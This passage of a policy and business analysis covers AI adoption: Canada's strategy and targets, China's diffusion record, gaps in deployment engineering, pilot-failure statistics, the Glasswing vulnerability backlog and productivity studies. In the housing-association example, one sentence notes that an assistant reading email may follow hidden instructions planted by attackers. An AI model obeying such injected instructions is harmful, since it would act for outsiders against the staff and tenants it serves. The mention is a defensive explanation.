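| AI Safety Institute | 50 | Testing models and tracking risks |
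| Creative Technology Program | 50 | Helping artists and other creators use AI |

At most C$700 million of this is mainly for getting AI into use outside the technology industry. That is the regional and health-mission money, and some of the regional money will help companies sell AI products. A further C$500 million programme at the state-owned Business Development Bank of Canada helps smaller firms finance AI tools. Apart from the regional money, the two biggest items support infrastructure and AI companies. Research also gets more, with the number of CIFAR chairs rising from 130 to nearly 200.

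Training for users reaches the most people and costs very little. In June the government promised AI literacy courses for a million students entering college or university, and training for more than 3,000 teachers. By September it had raised its target for teachers to more than 50,000 (Friesen, 2026, *Ottawa puts $13 million into AI literacy*). The C$13 million in funding comes to about C$12 for each person it is meant to reach. That can pay for a share of a free online course, but not for someone to visit a workplace and help staff change how they do a task.

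The plan for the deployment layer is vaguer. The government promises up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and placements, but half of these are student placements and summer jobs. Only 10,000 come through Mitacs, which places researchers and students with employers and whose ADOPT programme seems closest to deployment work. A summer student could help a shop try out a chatbot, but would probably struggle to connect an AI system to its stock records and wouldn't be there to repair it after the summer. The government also asks the AI institutes to write deployment guides for particular industries and provide technical help. None of the strategy's headline targets counts people who can put AI systems into production.

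### What the critics say

The Canadian centre of the think tank ITIF welcomed the strategy's focus on use but criticised its reliance on funding. *Canada's AI Strategy Rightly Targets Adoption, but Funding Alone Won't Get Results* (2026) argues that loans and grants make AI cheaper, but most firms that don't use AI are held back by not knowing what it would do for them. The centre's head of policy, Lawrence Zhang, recommends testbeds, where firms can watch AI working in a business like theirs, and extension services, which send advisers to firms. This criticism fits the survey results better than the government's emphasis on trust does. The regional agencies could spend their C$500 million on testbeds and extension services, but the strategy doesn't require them to.

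Other critics want the strategy to give more attention to Canadian AI companies. Lucy Hargreaves of Build Canada, a group that promotes policy ideas from entrepreneurs, called it a plan to get Canadians to use AI rather than develop it. She also said it adds a dozen programmes to the 130 or more that founders already can't navigate. Jim Balsillie, a former head of the company that made the BlackBerry phone, said the strategy lacked focus and repeated the past decade's failed approaches. People in the technology industry also asked for clearer timelines, according to BetaKit's *Canada's AI strategy draws mixed reviews from across tech ecosystem*.

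*Canada Doesn't Need to Win the AI Race*, an essay from the Canadian Science Policy Centre, takes nearly the opposite view to Hargreaves. It argues that spending on domestic computing and models pays off only where firms can use the results, so the parts of the strategy on skills and adoption should come first. This is the better argument if the aim is productivity. But the government also wants to avoid depending on foreign suppliers, and for that purpose some spending on Canadian companies makes sense even when it adds few users.

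The strategy includes neither of the legal requirements unions had asked for, that employers retrain people who lose their jobs to AI and that they warn staff before introducing it. Helen Hayes, a researcher at Simon Fraser University, objects that teaching people about AI doesn't make the technology safe, so literacy courses may not produce the trust ministers expect.

### Whether 60% is a good target

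Canada has reached 19.2% and needs to gain about five percentage points a year to complete the rise from 12% to 60%. It gained six in the year to spring 2025 and seven in the year after. At the latest rate, it would reach 60% in early 2032.

The later gains are likely to be harder. Now, 19.2% of businesses use AI and 40.0% think it irrelevant. If those groups don't overlap, the remaining 40.8% neither use AI nor think it irrelevant. To reach its 60% target, Canada would have to persuade all of that remaining group to adopt AI, or persuade some of the businesses that think it irrelevant.

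Progress toward the target may also be hard to measure, because Statistics Canada is ending the survey behind it and will publish business figures from a new programme, TechStat, from 2027. If the new questionnaire asks about AI in any part of a business, reported adoption could jump without any firm changing what it does, as happened in the United States. The agency could prevent this confusion by asking both the old and new questions for a year or two.

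A more basic criticism is that adoption is an input to productivity and job growth. The Canadian Science Policy Centre's *We Should Not Care So Much About AI Adoption Rates* (2026) calls the 60% a number "made for the headlines" and questions whether those gains will follow from it. Vass Bednar, who runs a Canadian policy institute, similarly told the *Globe and Mail* that the strategy takes those gains on faith. The survey counts a firm as an adopter whether AI runs its warehouse or writes a few product descriptions, so a government that pays its agencies to raise the rate may get many minor uses of AI.

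### How Ding measured China's deficit

Jeffrey Ding's argument that China is better at inventing technologies than at spreading them relies mainly on two international indexes. He set out the numbers for a commission of the US Congress in *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (Ding, 2023).

The first is the Global Innovation Index, an annual ranking by the World Intellectual Property Organization. Ding sorted some of the indicators in the 2020 edition into two groups. The innovation capacity group included the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms. The diffusion capacity group included the strength of links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's world rank within each group, so a lower number is better.

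| | Average rank, innovation | Average rank, diffusion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 |

China was almost level with the United States in innovation but about 20 places behind in diffusion. The second index, the International Telecommunication Union's ICT Development Index, already measures access to computers and networks and how much people use them, so Ding did not need to split it. China came 83rd in the 2017 edition, 67 places below the United States.

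The method probably exaggerates the gap. Indicators based only on the top three universities or companies favour large countries, because a country of 1.4 billion people can have three excellent universities and three huge companies even if most of its others are ordinary. Diffusion indicators describe the whole economy, so they don't favour large countries in this way. This may be one reason the United States also does worse on diffusion. It doesn't explain why China's difference is more than twice as large, but China was also much poorer, and poorer countries tend to have fewer computers and slower networks, however good they are at spreading technology.

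Ding's evidence on AI skills supports the same conclusion, but it relies on a measure of research. He treated having at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference as the minimum standard for a university to train ordinary AI engineers. In 2020–2021, 29 universities in China and 159 in the United States met it. But a college can train good deployment engineers without doing research, and many of the evening schools and land-grant colleges in Ding's historical cases would have looked weak by this standard.

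A better sign of a diffusion problem is the weak connection between China's universities and employers. Between 2015 and 2019, American researchers in industry and academia wrote more than twice as many AI papers together as their Chinese counterparts did. China's state news agency listed the lack of exchange between industry and academia as one of five weaknesses in the country's AI workforce. Ding also notes that China reliably met its targets for research spending but not those for education. In 2018 it spent a smaller share of its economy on public education than Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico or South Africa did, which suggests that it neglected the people who would later become ordinary engineers and users.

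The argument was reasonable for the years it covered, but Ding's 2024 essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute still relied on the 2020–2021 university count and the ICT ranking. All of this evidence predates ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and some of it is now about nine years old.

### "AI Plus" and what has changed since

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published the "AI Plus" plan, which comes close to what Ding means by a diffusion policy. It aims to bring AI into six broad areas, including industry, consumer goods, public services and government. It sets targets of more than 70% use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030 for "intelligent terminals" and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision).

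These targets are much higher than Canada's and come much sooner, but the plan doesn't say what the percentages are percentages of. Terminals can include phones and computers with AI features, so China could pass 70% as people replace their old phones, without any change in how factories work. Local officials will also want to report success, and Soviet experience with output targets is a good reason to check their reports.

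Industrial robots are the clearest case of change. Ding, using sources from 2019 and 2020, listed them among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt. In 2024 Chinese factories installed about 295,000 robots, 54% of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics. China also has far more factory workers than any other country, so the total overstates how heavily a typical factory uses robots. Still, it is hard to describe China as slow to adopt robots when it installs more than the rest of the world combined. Adopting robots doesn't show that the same factories are good at using AI software. Japan, for example, led in continuous casting and then fell behind in computers.

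Open-weight models could also help, since Chinese companies release many of the best ones. Sinica's *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, an interview with Ding, asks whether this enthusiasm for open source is closing China's diffusion deficit. Download counts can't answer that, because they include hobbyists and foreign companies. When an American startup builds on a Chinese model, the diffusion happens in the United States.

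China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, about 43% of its population, according to a 2026 report from the China Internet Network Information Center, the official body that surveys internet use. A year earlier it had 249 million. The Canadian government puts individual use in Canada at 37%, but the two figures were measured differently, so they can't be used to tell which country is ahead.

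Fast consumer adoption doesn't contradict Ding. He already accepted that China had spread mobile payments very quickly, and he treated consumer technology as an exception to a slower pattern in business. Routine AI use across many Chinese industries, at a rate similar to that of American or European ones, would contradict him. The figures on robots, phones and chatbot users don't measure that. Measuring it would take a random sample of firms, including small ones far from the coast, and a question as specific as Statistics Canada's.

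The broad claim that China is slow to spread technology looks weaker than it did in 2023, mainly because of the evidence on robots. The narrower claim that Chinese businesses lag in using AI for ordinary work may well be true, but it lacks current evidence. WIPO's *China ranking in the Global Innovation Index 2024* (2024) puts China 11th of 133 economies, but that overall rank mixes innovation and diffusion, which Ding set out to separate. Repeating his split with the latest edition would be a simple first check, though WIPO warns that changes in data and method make its rankings hard to compare between years.

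## Organisations with research staff and too few deployment engineers

A single firm or agency can also have the imbalance that critics see in Canada and China. Its researchers build prototypes that work well in demonstrations, but a year later hardly anyone in the organisation uses them.

Suppose a water company hires eight data scientists to predict which of its pipes will burst. After three months they have a model that, in tests on old records, identifies most of the pipes that later failed. The directors watch a demonstration and approve two more projects. But nobody has asked the IT department whether the model can read live sensor data, or asked the repair crews whether they would dig up a road based on its predictions. The data scientists can't settle either question themselves, and the new projects are more interesting, so the burst model goes unused.

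Nobody in this example has done a bad job. The company hired data scientists to build models, and they built one. The directors can see a demonstration but not a missing data connection, so they pay for more demonstrations. The IT department has its own work and first hears about the project when someone asks it to take the project over.

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues drew on their experience at Google to warn that the model is only a small part of the code in a working machine learning system. Much of the rest is "glue code", which gets data into and out of the model. They suggested that a mature system might be at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% glue code, though this was an illustration from experience, not a measurement from a sample of systems. An organisation that rents a language model today writes almost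 no model code, but it still needs glue code.

Sculley and colleagues thought the problem came partly from separating researchers and engineers. Researchers hand over a package whose workings the engineers can't see, and the engineers then write more and more code to work around it.

### From pilot to production

A prototype usually runs on a file that someone exported and tidied by hand. A live system needs a data pipeline, software that fetches new data, puts it in the right form and raises an alarm when some is missing. Building the pipeline can expose faults in the prototype. For instance, the water company's records might include notes that crews wrote after a burst. A model trained on those notes would perform very well on old records but fail on live ones, because the crews wouldn't have written the notes yet.

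The results also have to appear in software people already use. A list of risky pipes won't help a repair planner much unless it is in the system that schedules the crews. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams whose AI agents were in production or on trial. Seventeen had written their own software to run the agent instead of a ready-made framework, partly because they had to connect it to their company's data and systems. In five cases, old systems and existing security or compliance rules limited what the agent could do or where the team could use it.

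Someone has to decide on access rights. A prototype often runs under the researcher's own account, which may have access to far more records than a repair planner should see. In a survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data. One team they interviewed gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it. Another let its agent read live systems and write bug reports, but not change anything. The model's output needs controls too, because other departments may build systems on its predictions without telling anyone, and those systems may break when the model changes.

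Testing on real cases can take months. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks with known answers, and relied on user feedback, comparing versions and watching the system in use. Teams in regulated fields had little public data to test on, so they had to build test sets with experts. Some mistakes are also slow to appear. If an agent handles a medical insurance request badly, the team may not find out until the patient's approval is late or the insurer loses money.

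A system that passed its tests can fail later without anyone changing the model, so someone has to monitor it. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a company that introduces new product numbers but leaves the old ones in its data. The model still uses the old numbers for some products. A year later, an engineer deletes the code that fills them in, and the model fails on those products.

Deployed systems also need regular repairs, because suppliers keep replacing their models. Some teams found that a newer, more capable model broke an agent whose instructions they had written for the old one, so they had to keep the old model running as well. Leftover code can also be expensive. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

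Each AI system needs a named owner who has a budget for it, responds when it fails and can switch it off. If the only person who understands the system is a data scientist who has moved to another project, it has no owner in practice.

### Other reasons projects fail

A shortage of deployment staff is only one explanation for failed projects. For RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, published in 2024, researchers at the American think tank interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers from industry and academia. The interviews with people in industry pointed to five causes:

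- leaders who chose the wrong problems or underestimated the time and cost of preparing data
- technical staff who cared more about the technology than the problem
- unsuitable data
- too little investment in infrastructure
- technology that wasn't ready for the task

The infrastructure failures are the closest match to a shortage of deployment staff. According to the technology news site ITPro, they included a lack of skills and models that couldn't move from testing to production. RAND put leadership first among the causes of failure, which is a good reason not to treat every failed project as a staffing problem. However, the interviewees build models and may notice their managers' mistakes more readily than their own.

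RAND's researchers took the 80% failure rate for AI projects from earlier estimates and did not measure it themselves, though later articles often credit RAND with the finding.

Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* (2025) describes a study in which three researchers followed software developers at a multinational fashion company for four years. The developers built a tool for distributing products to shops, which succeeded, and then a tool for raising the ratio of sales to staff costs, which failed. The same people worked on both, so a lack of engineering skill is unlikely to explain the difference.

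For the first tool, the developers could consult about ten specialists who shared a boss, did the same task and wanted help with it. The second required the knowledge of nearly 200 store managers, who had different bosses, ran very different shops and often thought the measure had little to do with running a shop well. The second project would probably have struggled even with twice as many engineers, because they would still have needed the managers' time. Two projects in one company are too few to show how common this problem is.

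### How many pilots get through

Estimates of how many pilots reach production vary widely, partly because companies define "pilot" and "production" differently. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 senior leaders in August and September 2025, and only a quarter had moved 40% or more of their pilots into production, according to the website State of AI. The software company WorkOS (2025) cites a survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence in which the average organisation scrapped 46% of its trial projects before production. Scrapping a trial isn't always a failure, because a company that runs ten cheap trials and keeps the best five may be doing better than one that runs two and keeps both.

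*AlphaEval* (2026) reports a survey with responses from 27 AI product companies, collected in December 2025 and January 2026. Six had reached deployment at scale. Only three had structured test sets that ran automatically, and seven had no explicit criteria for judging their product. All 27 had links to a startup accelerator, so many of them were probably just young companies. Still, a company without criteria will find it hard to tell when a pilot is ready.

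Pan and colleagues studied only systems already in use, so their findings show what successful teams worked on but not how often projects fail. Fourteen of the 20 teams they interviewed used suppliers' models without further training. In their survey of people with deployed agents, 38% ranked reliability and related technical performance as their top priority, far more than chose compliance or governance. The teams made agents more reliable mainly through ordinary engineering, such as fixed sequences of steps, limited permissions and human approval. The study ended in November 2025, and newer models may need fewer of these limits.

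### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

The best-known figure on failed pilots comes from *The GenAI Divide* by Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), a report from Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Between January and June 2025 they interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They then estimated how many organisations had reached each stage.

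| Share of organisations that had | General-purpose chatbots | Tools for a particular task |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| Run a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented them | 40% | 5% |

The 95% figure covers every organisation that had not successfully implemented a task-specific tool, including the 80% that had never piloted one and so could not have had a failed pilot. Of the 20% that had run a pilot, a quarter succeeded, which gives a failure rate of 75%. This rate counts organisations, so one with ten pilots has the same weight as one with a single pilot. For general-purpose chatbots, four in five organisations that ran a pilot went on to implement them.

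The definition of success was also demanding and subjective. A task-specific tool counted only if users or executives said it had caused a "marked and sustained" improvement in productivity or profit. A tool that saved each employee ten minutes a day might not count. Elsewhere, Challapally and colleagues use very different outcomes to explain the figure. They describe the 5% as tools that reached production or as pilots worth millions, and the other 95% as organisations getting "zero return". Fortune (2025), which helped spread the figure, described the 5% as pilots that achieved rapid revenue growth. It also gave the sample as 150 interviews and 350 employees, which doesn't match the report.

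Some of the "failures" may also have been unfinished projects, because large companies took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full implementation and the research lasted only six. If the estimates come from the 52 organisations interviewed, 5% is only two or three of them. Challapally and colleagues call the figures "directionally accurate" and warn that definitions of success may differ between organisations, but people rarely mention those warnings when they quote the headline.

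The MIT team also had a stake in the diagnosis. They blamed tools that don't remember or learn from feedback, and named NANDA's own framework for connecting AI agents as part of the solution. They said talent was not the main barrier, but many of the complaints they recorded were about tools that fitted badly with existing work and systems, a problem deployment engineers could often fix. The study is reasonable evidence that custom tools are harder to get into use than chatbots, but managers can't use it to estimate the odds that a particular pilot will fail.

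### Forward deployed engineers

AI companies have started to supply the missing skills themselves. A forward deployed engineer works inside a customer's organisation, where they build AI applications and fit them to the customer's systems. Liang reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google turn to deployment engineers as AI focus shifts* (2026) that by June 2026 all three companies were turning to these engineers, and that the industry was competing to hire them.

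Intel Capital's *B(I)ack to the (AI) Future* describes three companies' investments in AI deployment. In May 2026 OpenAI launched a deployment company with more than $4 billion in funding, built around Tomoro, a London AI consultancy that OpenAI acquired. At about the same time, Anthropic set up a services company for mid-size businesses, backed by Goldman Sachs and two investment firms. Microsoft has a $2.5 billion programme that places 6,000 engineers with customers. Intel Capital is a technology investor, so it has an interest in promoting this market.

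The companies that employ many of the world's best AI researchers seem to have decided that their customers need more than better models to put AI into production. Spending on this scale is stronger evidence of a shortage than a survey answer, because a company that misjudges the need loses money. But these companies would have reasons to spend it even if the shortage were modest. Each application their engineers build can bring in fees for running the model and make it harder for the customer to leave. An engineer from OpenAI is also unlikely to tell a client that a rival's cheaper model would do, or that the job needs only an ordinary database search.

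Employers report a shortage as well. For the *2026 State of Tech Talent Report*, Gerosa, Lawson and Hermansen (2026) surveyed 400 people who hire or train technical staff. 57% said their organisation had a gap in operating and monitoring AI systems, though only 20% called it significant. The share short of people for AI engineering and operations was 47%, down from 59% in the previous year's survey. The publisher, the Linux Foundation, sells training, so it also benefits from talk of a skills gap. The fall from 59% is easier to trust because reporting a smaller shortage doesn't help sell training.

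### Thousands of security flaws waiting for repair

Computer security has a similar backlog, which outsiders can partly count. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic also uses the model to search open-source software, which is often maintained by volunteers, and keeps a public ledger of the results. As with building a prototype, finding a flaw achieves little until someone confirms it, repairs the code and gets the repair to users.

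By early November Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings but made only 7,349 public, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a review by the security firm VulnCheck. The public ledger listed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Most of the other public entries were duplicates or findings Anthropic had withdrawn.

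Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. At that rate, maintainers would need more than 50 years to clear the 4,866, which suggests the ledger is missing some repairs. An earlier review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws while its ledger had 202. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model.

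Even so, the shortage of people is real. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, Anthropic described human capacity to check, report and repair flaws as the bottleneck. Some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly. Matt Caswell, who runs the organisation behind the encryption software OpenSSL, makes the same case from a maintainer's perspective in *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* (Caswell, 2026).

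Weak reports make the backlog worse, because someone has to read them before rejecting them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, according to VulnCheck. Garrity found that, of the flaws both the model and the maintainers had assessed, the model rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%.

Companies with their own staff did much better. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's security product used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic, which has a product to sell, plausibly explains that businesses were repairing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a slower disclosure process. AI helped with the repairs, but each company also had someone with the authority and paid time to make them.

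### Warning signs

A manager can look for signs of the same problem without a technical audit:

- A prototype runs only on one person's laptop or under one person's account.
- The research team reports demonstrations and accuracy scores, but nobody reports how many people used each system last week.
- IT and security staff first hear about a project when the model is finished.
- A pilot has no end date and no agreed result that would lead to its launch or cancellation.
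- The budget stops at launch.
- Nobody knows whom to call when a live system gives a wrong answer.

A new research team will show several of these signs in its first months, but they are worrying only if they are still there a year or two later.

### Hire, retrain, contract or buy

Hiring makes most sense when an organisation will need deployment skills for years and nobody on the staff has them. An engineer who has put similar systems into production can spot problems that a beginner would learn about only from a failure. However, in the survey by Gerosa and colleagues, 46% said the search for the right candidate could delay projects, and respondents estimated that 28% of new technical staff left within six months.

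Retraining was the most common response to skills gaps, chosen by 57% of organisations compared with 49% for hiring. Respondents said that hiring and onboarding a new person took 53% longer than retraining. The Linux Foundation has an interest in training, so these figures may slightly overstate the case for it, but existing staff do already know the systems. At the water company, an IT engineer who has looked after the scheduling software for ten years may learn to run a model sooner than a data scientist could learn the scheduling software. However, 37% of respondents acknowledged that retraining suits highly specialised work less well. An organisation that needs someone to defend AI agents against attack, for example, may have to recruit.

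A contractor or forward deployed engineer is useful for a job with a clear end, such as connecting a model to one records system, or when the organisation needs someone sooner than it can hire. When the contractor leaves, the organisation may lose the knowledge of how the system works. The contract should therefore name the employee who will own the system, require that person to work alongside the contractor from the start, and give the organisation the code and test cases. If the engineer comes from a model company, someone independent should check whether a cheaper model would do.

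Finished products are usually the best choice for tasks that many organisations share, such as summarising calls or sorting invoices, because the supplier spreads the engineering over all its customers. Challapally and colleagues found that about 67% of tools built with outside partners reached deployment, compared with 33% of those built in-house. This is weak evidence, because the rates are hard to reconcile with their 5% and, as they admit, the organisations that chose partners may have been more capable to begin with. A product is a poor fit when the task depends on unusual local data, as the burst model does.

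An organisation can also rearrange the people it has. Sculley and colleagues recommend putting researchers and engineers on the same team, so that the people who build a model also have to deal with its problems in use. The Stanford researchers suggest appointing a go-between to carry knowledge between developers and the rest of the staff, and want managers to require experts to answer developers' questions. Neither step requires a large hiring budget, but both take researchers and experts away from other work. That matters little when deployment is the limiting layer. The water company could move two of its eight data scientists into the team that runs the scheduling software, and put the two new projects on hold until repair planners are using the burst model.

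## AI tools adopted without data, systems or training

An organisation can also have the opposite problem from the water company's, where hundreds of people use AI and hardly anyone supports them. This happens easily because a manager can buy an AI assistant for the whole staff in an afternoon, while sorting out the records it needs might take two years.

Suppose a housing association, a non-profit landlord, gives an AI assistant to all 900 staff. After a month, 600 have tried it and the directors call the launch a success. A year later, tenants still wait three weeks for a repair, and nobody can say what the assistant has changed.

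### What goes wrong

The assistant has no access to the repairs system. If a housing officer asks why a tenant's boiler keeps failing, it gives general advice about boilers unless the officer copies in three years of engineers' notes by hand. Most staff don't bother, and instead use the assistant for emails and meeting notes, which need no company data.

Connecting the assistant to the association's files would help, but it can create security gaps. Someone may once have shared a folder of eviction cases with all staff by mistake. Few people would have found it, but an assistant that searches every file its user can open may quote from it in seconds. If the assistant also reads incoming email, attackers can send messages with hidden instructions, which it may follow. The association has almost no deployment staff, who would normally correct the folder's permissions and limit what the assistant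 can do.

Some employees turn to private chatbots instead. An officer might paste a tenant's medical history into one to draft a letter about rehousing, and the association would have no record of where the information went. A ban on private chatbots is hard to enforce when the approved tool can't do the job.

Errors get through because nobody is responsible for checking for them. A letter drafted by an AI assistant might read well but give the wrong notice period for a rent increase. An officer writing the letter from scratch would probably have looked the period up. Training can teach staff which facts to check, but they also need time to check them and a reliable source to use.

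Even when the assistant works well, the time it saves may not shorten tenants' wait for repairs. If each of the 900 staff saves 20 minutes a day, the total is 1,500 hours a week, as much as 40 full-time employees work. But the time is saved in small pieces, mostly by people who aren't plumbers, and tenants are waiting because there are too few plumbers. To shorten the wait, managers would have to combine some office jobs as people left and spend the saved salaries on repairs. Even if tenants notice no change, staff may still value a less hurried day, and that is a benefit too.

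### A football match that never happened

In 2025 West Midlands Police, an English force, helped to justify banning supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham. Its report referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham, a London club, that had never taken place. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that the force later admitted the error came from Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

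The chief constable, Craig Guildford, at first told MPs that the force had not used AI. He corrected this on 14 January 2026 in a letter to a parliamentary committee, which the website Commsrisk quotes. By then another witness had told the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, that the false match came from a Copilot search. HMICFRS had also reviewed documents and video recordings, and spoken to police commanders in the Netherlands who had dealt with Maccabi supporters at a match in Amsterdam.

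Guildford then retired. His replacement paused the force's use of Copilot, according to The JC, a Jewish newspaper in London, and the police complaints watchdog began an investigation.

Anyone with a list of the club's past matches could have found the error quickly. The force had a tool that sometimes makes up facts, but its checks did not require anyone to trace this claim to a reliable source. Its chief constable didn't know how his own staff had used the tool. Henley Business School's *Why the West Midlands Police AI error is a wake-up call* reasonably treats the case as a failure of governance and of leaders' understanding. But the chief inspector had wider concerns about how the force handled intelligence, so training staff to use Copilot would not have made the report sound.

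Buying a licence also does not settle which decisions staff may use the tool for. According to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026), the same watchdog was investigating a senior detective in Derbyshire in October 2026 for allegedly using Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases. The allegations are unproven.

### Li and Liu's study of Canadian firms

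Incidents like this can't show whether AI usually brings less benefit to organisations that lack the data, systems and training to support it. Jiang Li, of Canada's industry department, and Huju Liu, of Statistics Canada, compared many firms instead. They linked the 2019 and 2021 rounds of a survey on digital technology to administrative records on the same firms. Statistics Canada's *Artificial intelligence adoption and productivity in Canadian firms* (2026) summarises the results.

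Li and Liu found that firms that used data analytics were 15.0 percentage points more likely to use AI than otherwise similar firms that did not. The difference was 8.1 points for advanced robotics, 3.0 for training staff in information technology, 2.8 for cloud computing and 2.0 for research and development. A firm that used AI was therefore likely to have several other advantages.

They then compared the labour productivity (output per unit of labour) of firms with and without AI. They did this three times, accounting for more differences between the firms each time.

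| Differences the comparison allows for | How much more productive AI users were |
|---|---|
| Industry, size, age, capital, ownership and foreign trade | 16.8% |
| The same, plus productivity before adopting AI | 10.2% |
| All of these, plus research, cloud computing, data analytics, robotics and training | 5.1%, not statistically significant |

The gap shrinks in the second row because firms that were already productive were more likely to adopt AI. It can shrink again in the third if AI users are also more likely to have data analytics, which can itself raise productivity. Suppose every firm with data analytics produces 120 units an hour, every firm without it produces 100, and AI has no effect. If 80% of AI users and 20% of other firms have data analytics, AI users average 116 units and the other firms average 104. AI users then look 11.5% more productive, but the gap disappears when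 they are compared with non-users separately among firms with data analytics and firms without it.

About 70% of the original gap in Li and Liu's study disappeared in this way. A minister who expected AI adoption to make firms 16.8% more productive would therefore be badly disappointed. The remaining 5.1% is not statistically significant, meaning the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero, but it could still be a real benefit.

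Li and Liu conclude that AI works best as part of wider investment in digital systems, skills and research. This may well be true, but their three comparisons can't establish it. The gap would shrink in the same way if data analytics and training made firms more productive and AI added nothing, as in the invented example. A better test would check whether AI brings a larger benefit in firms with data analytics than in firms without it, as it should if the two complement each other. Statistics Canada's article doesn't report this comparison.

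The third comparison could also understate AI's effect on productivity. Adopting AI may lead a firm to train its staff and move its records to the cloud. Holding those changes constant would then exclude the productivity gains that AI produces through them.

The age of the data matters even more. Both surveys came before ChatGPT, when using AI often meant training a model on the firm's own records, so a firm without data analytics could hardly start. Today such a firm can subscribe to a chatbot and have it draft letters the same day, so the link between AI and earlier investment may now be weaker, at least for simple uses.

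Li and Liu also found no significant relationship between adopting AI and short-term productivity growth. This result is consistent with AI having no effect, but also with it having large benefits that take years to arrive.

### A small example of the J-curve

Such a delay would fit the productivity J-curve, in which productivity dips and then climbs past its old level. The electrification of factories also fit this pattern.

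A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each produce ten units a year, or 1,000 in total. In the first year, it moves ten workers to cleaning up records, training colleagues and changing procedures. This work needs fewer people in later years, and AI gradually makes everyone else more productive.

| Year | Workers preparing or supporting AI | Units from each other worker | Total output | Gain or loss since the start |
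|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10.0 | 900 | −100 |
| 2 | 5 | 10.3 | 978.5 | −121.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 10.8 | 1,058.4 | −63.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 11.2 | 1,097.6 | +34.5 |

In the first year this firm is 10% less productive than an identical rival that ignored AI, and a director who reviewed the project after 18 months would see only losses. Annual output is above its old level by the third year, but the investment doesn't pay for itself until the fourth, when the firm is almost 10% more productive than the rival.

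Part of the dip may come from the way firms measure output. In the first year, the ten workers produce cleaner records and better-trained colleagues, which are valuable but don't appear in the sales figures. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson emphasised this explanation in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). If an accountant valued the preparation at 100 units, first-year productivity would not fall, but the firm would still have 100 fewer units to sell.

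A firm that buys licences and changes nothing else avoids the dip in the J-curve, but may also miss most of the rise. The manager of a failing project can also use the J-curve as an excuse, by saying that the benefits are still to come. It is safer to write down at the start what should have improved by the end of each year, and to stop the project if it hasn't.

### The dip in American factories

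The best direct evidence of a J-curve for AI comes from manufacturing. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to survey factories about their use of AI in 2017 and 2021. They combined the answers with almost a decade of records on tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses. The AI was mostly industrial, such as cameras that learn to spot faulty products.

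At first, plants with one standard deviation more AI use had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, after controlling for many other differences between plants, including their other digital technology. Total factor productivity measures output relative to all of a plant's inputs, not just its labour.

McElheran and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of AI from the reasons plants had for adopting it. They used differences in whether a lack of AI expertise had held plants back, and estimated a productivity loss of about 44%. That figure applies to businesses whose decision to adopt AI depended on having the expertise, and they warn that it doesn't represent digitally advanced firms that would have adopted AI anyway. The method also assumes that AI expertise affected productivity only by leading plants to adopt AI, which is hard to confirm. The 1.33% estimate is a better guide to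 the usual size of the dip, but weaker evidence that AI caused it.

Some of the disruption was directly visible in plants that used AI, which built up more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff. This suggests the dip was a real loss and not just a gap in the accounts.

Plants that had adopted AI early grew faster afterwards. Between 2017 and 2021, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity among younger plants. Across firms of all ages, the same difference in AI use was associated with 0.8% growth in employment, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5%. These results cover only businesses that survived, so they leave out any that failed partly because of AI projects.

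Older plants suffered most of the early losses. About half of their loss was associated with abandoning management routines that had worked well, such as regular ways of tracking production and dealing with problems. The study can't show why the plants dropped these routines. Managers may have thought the new system made them unnecessary, or they may not have had time for both. Either way, an older organisation has good reason to keep its existing checks until the new system has been shown to work.

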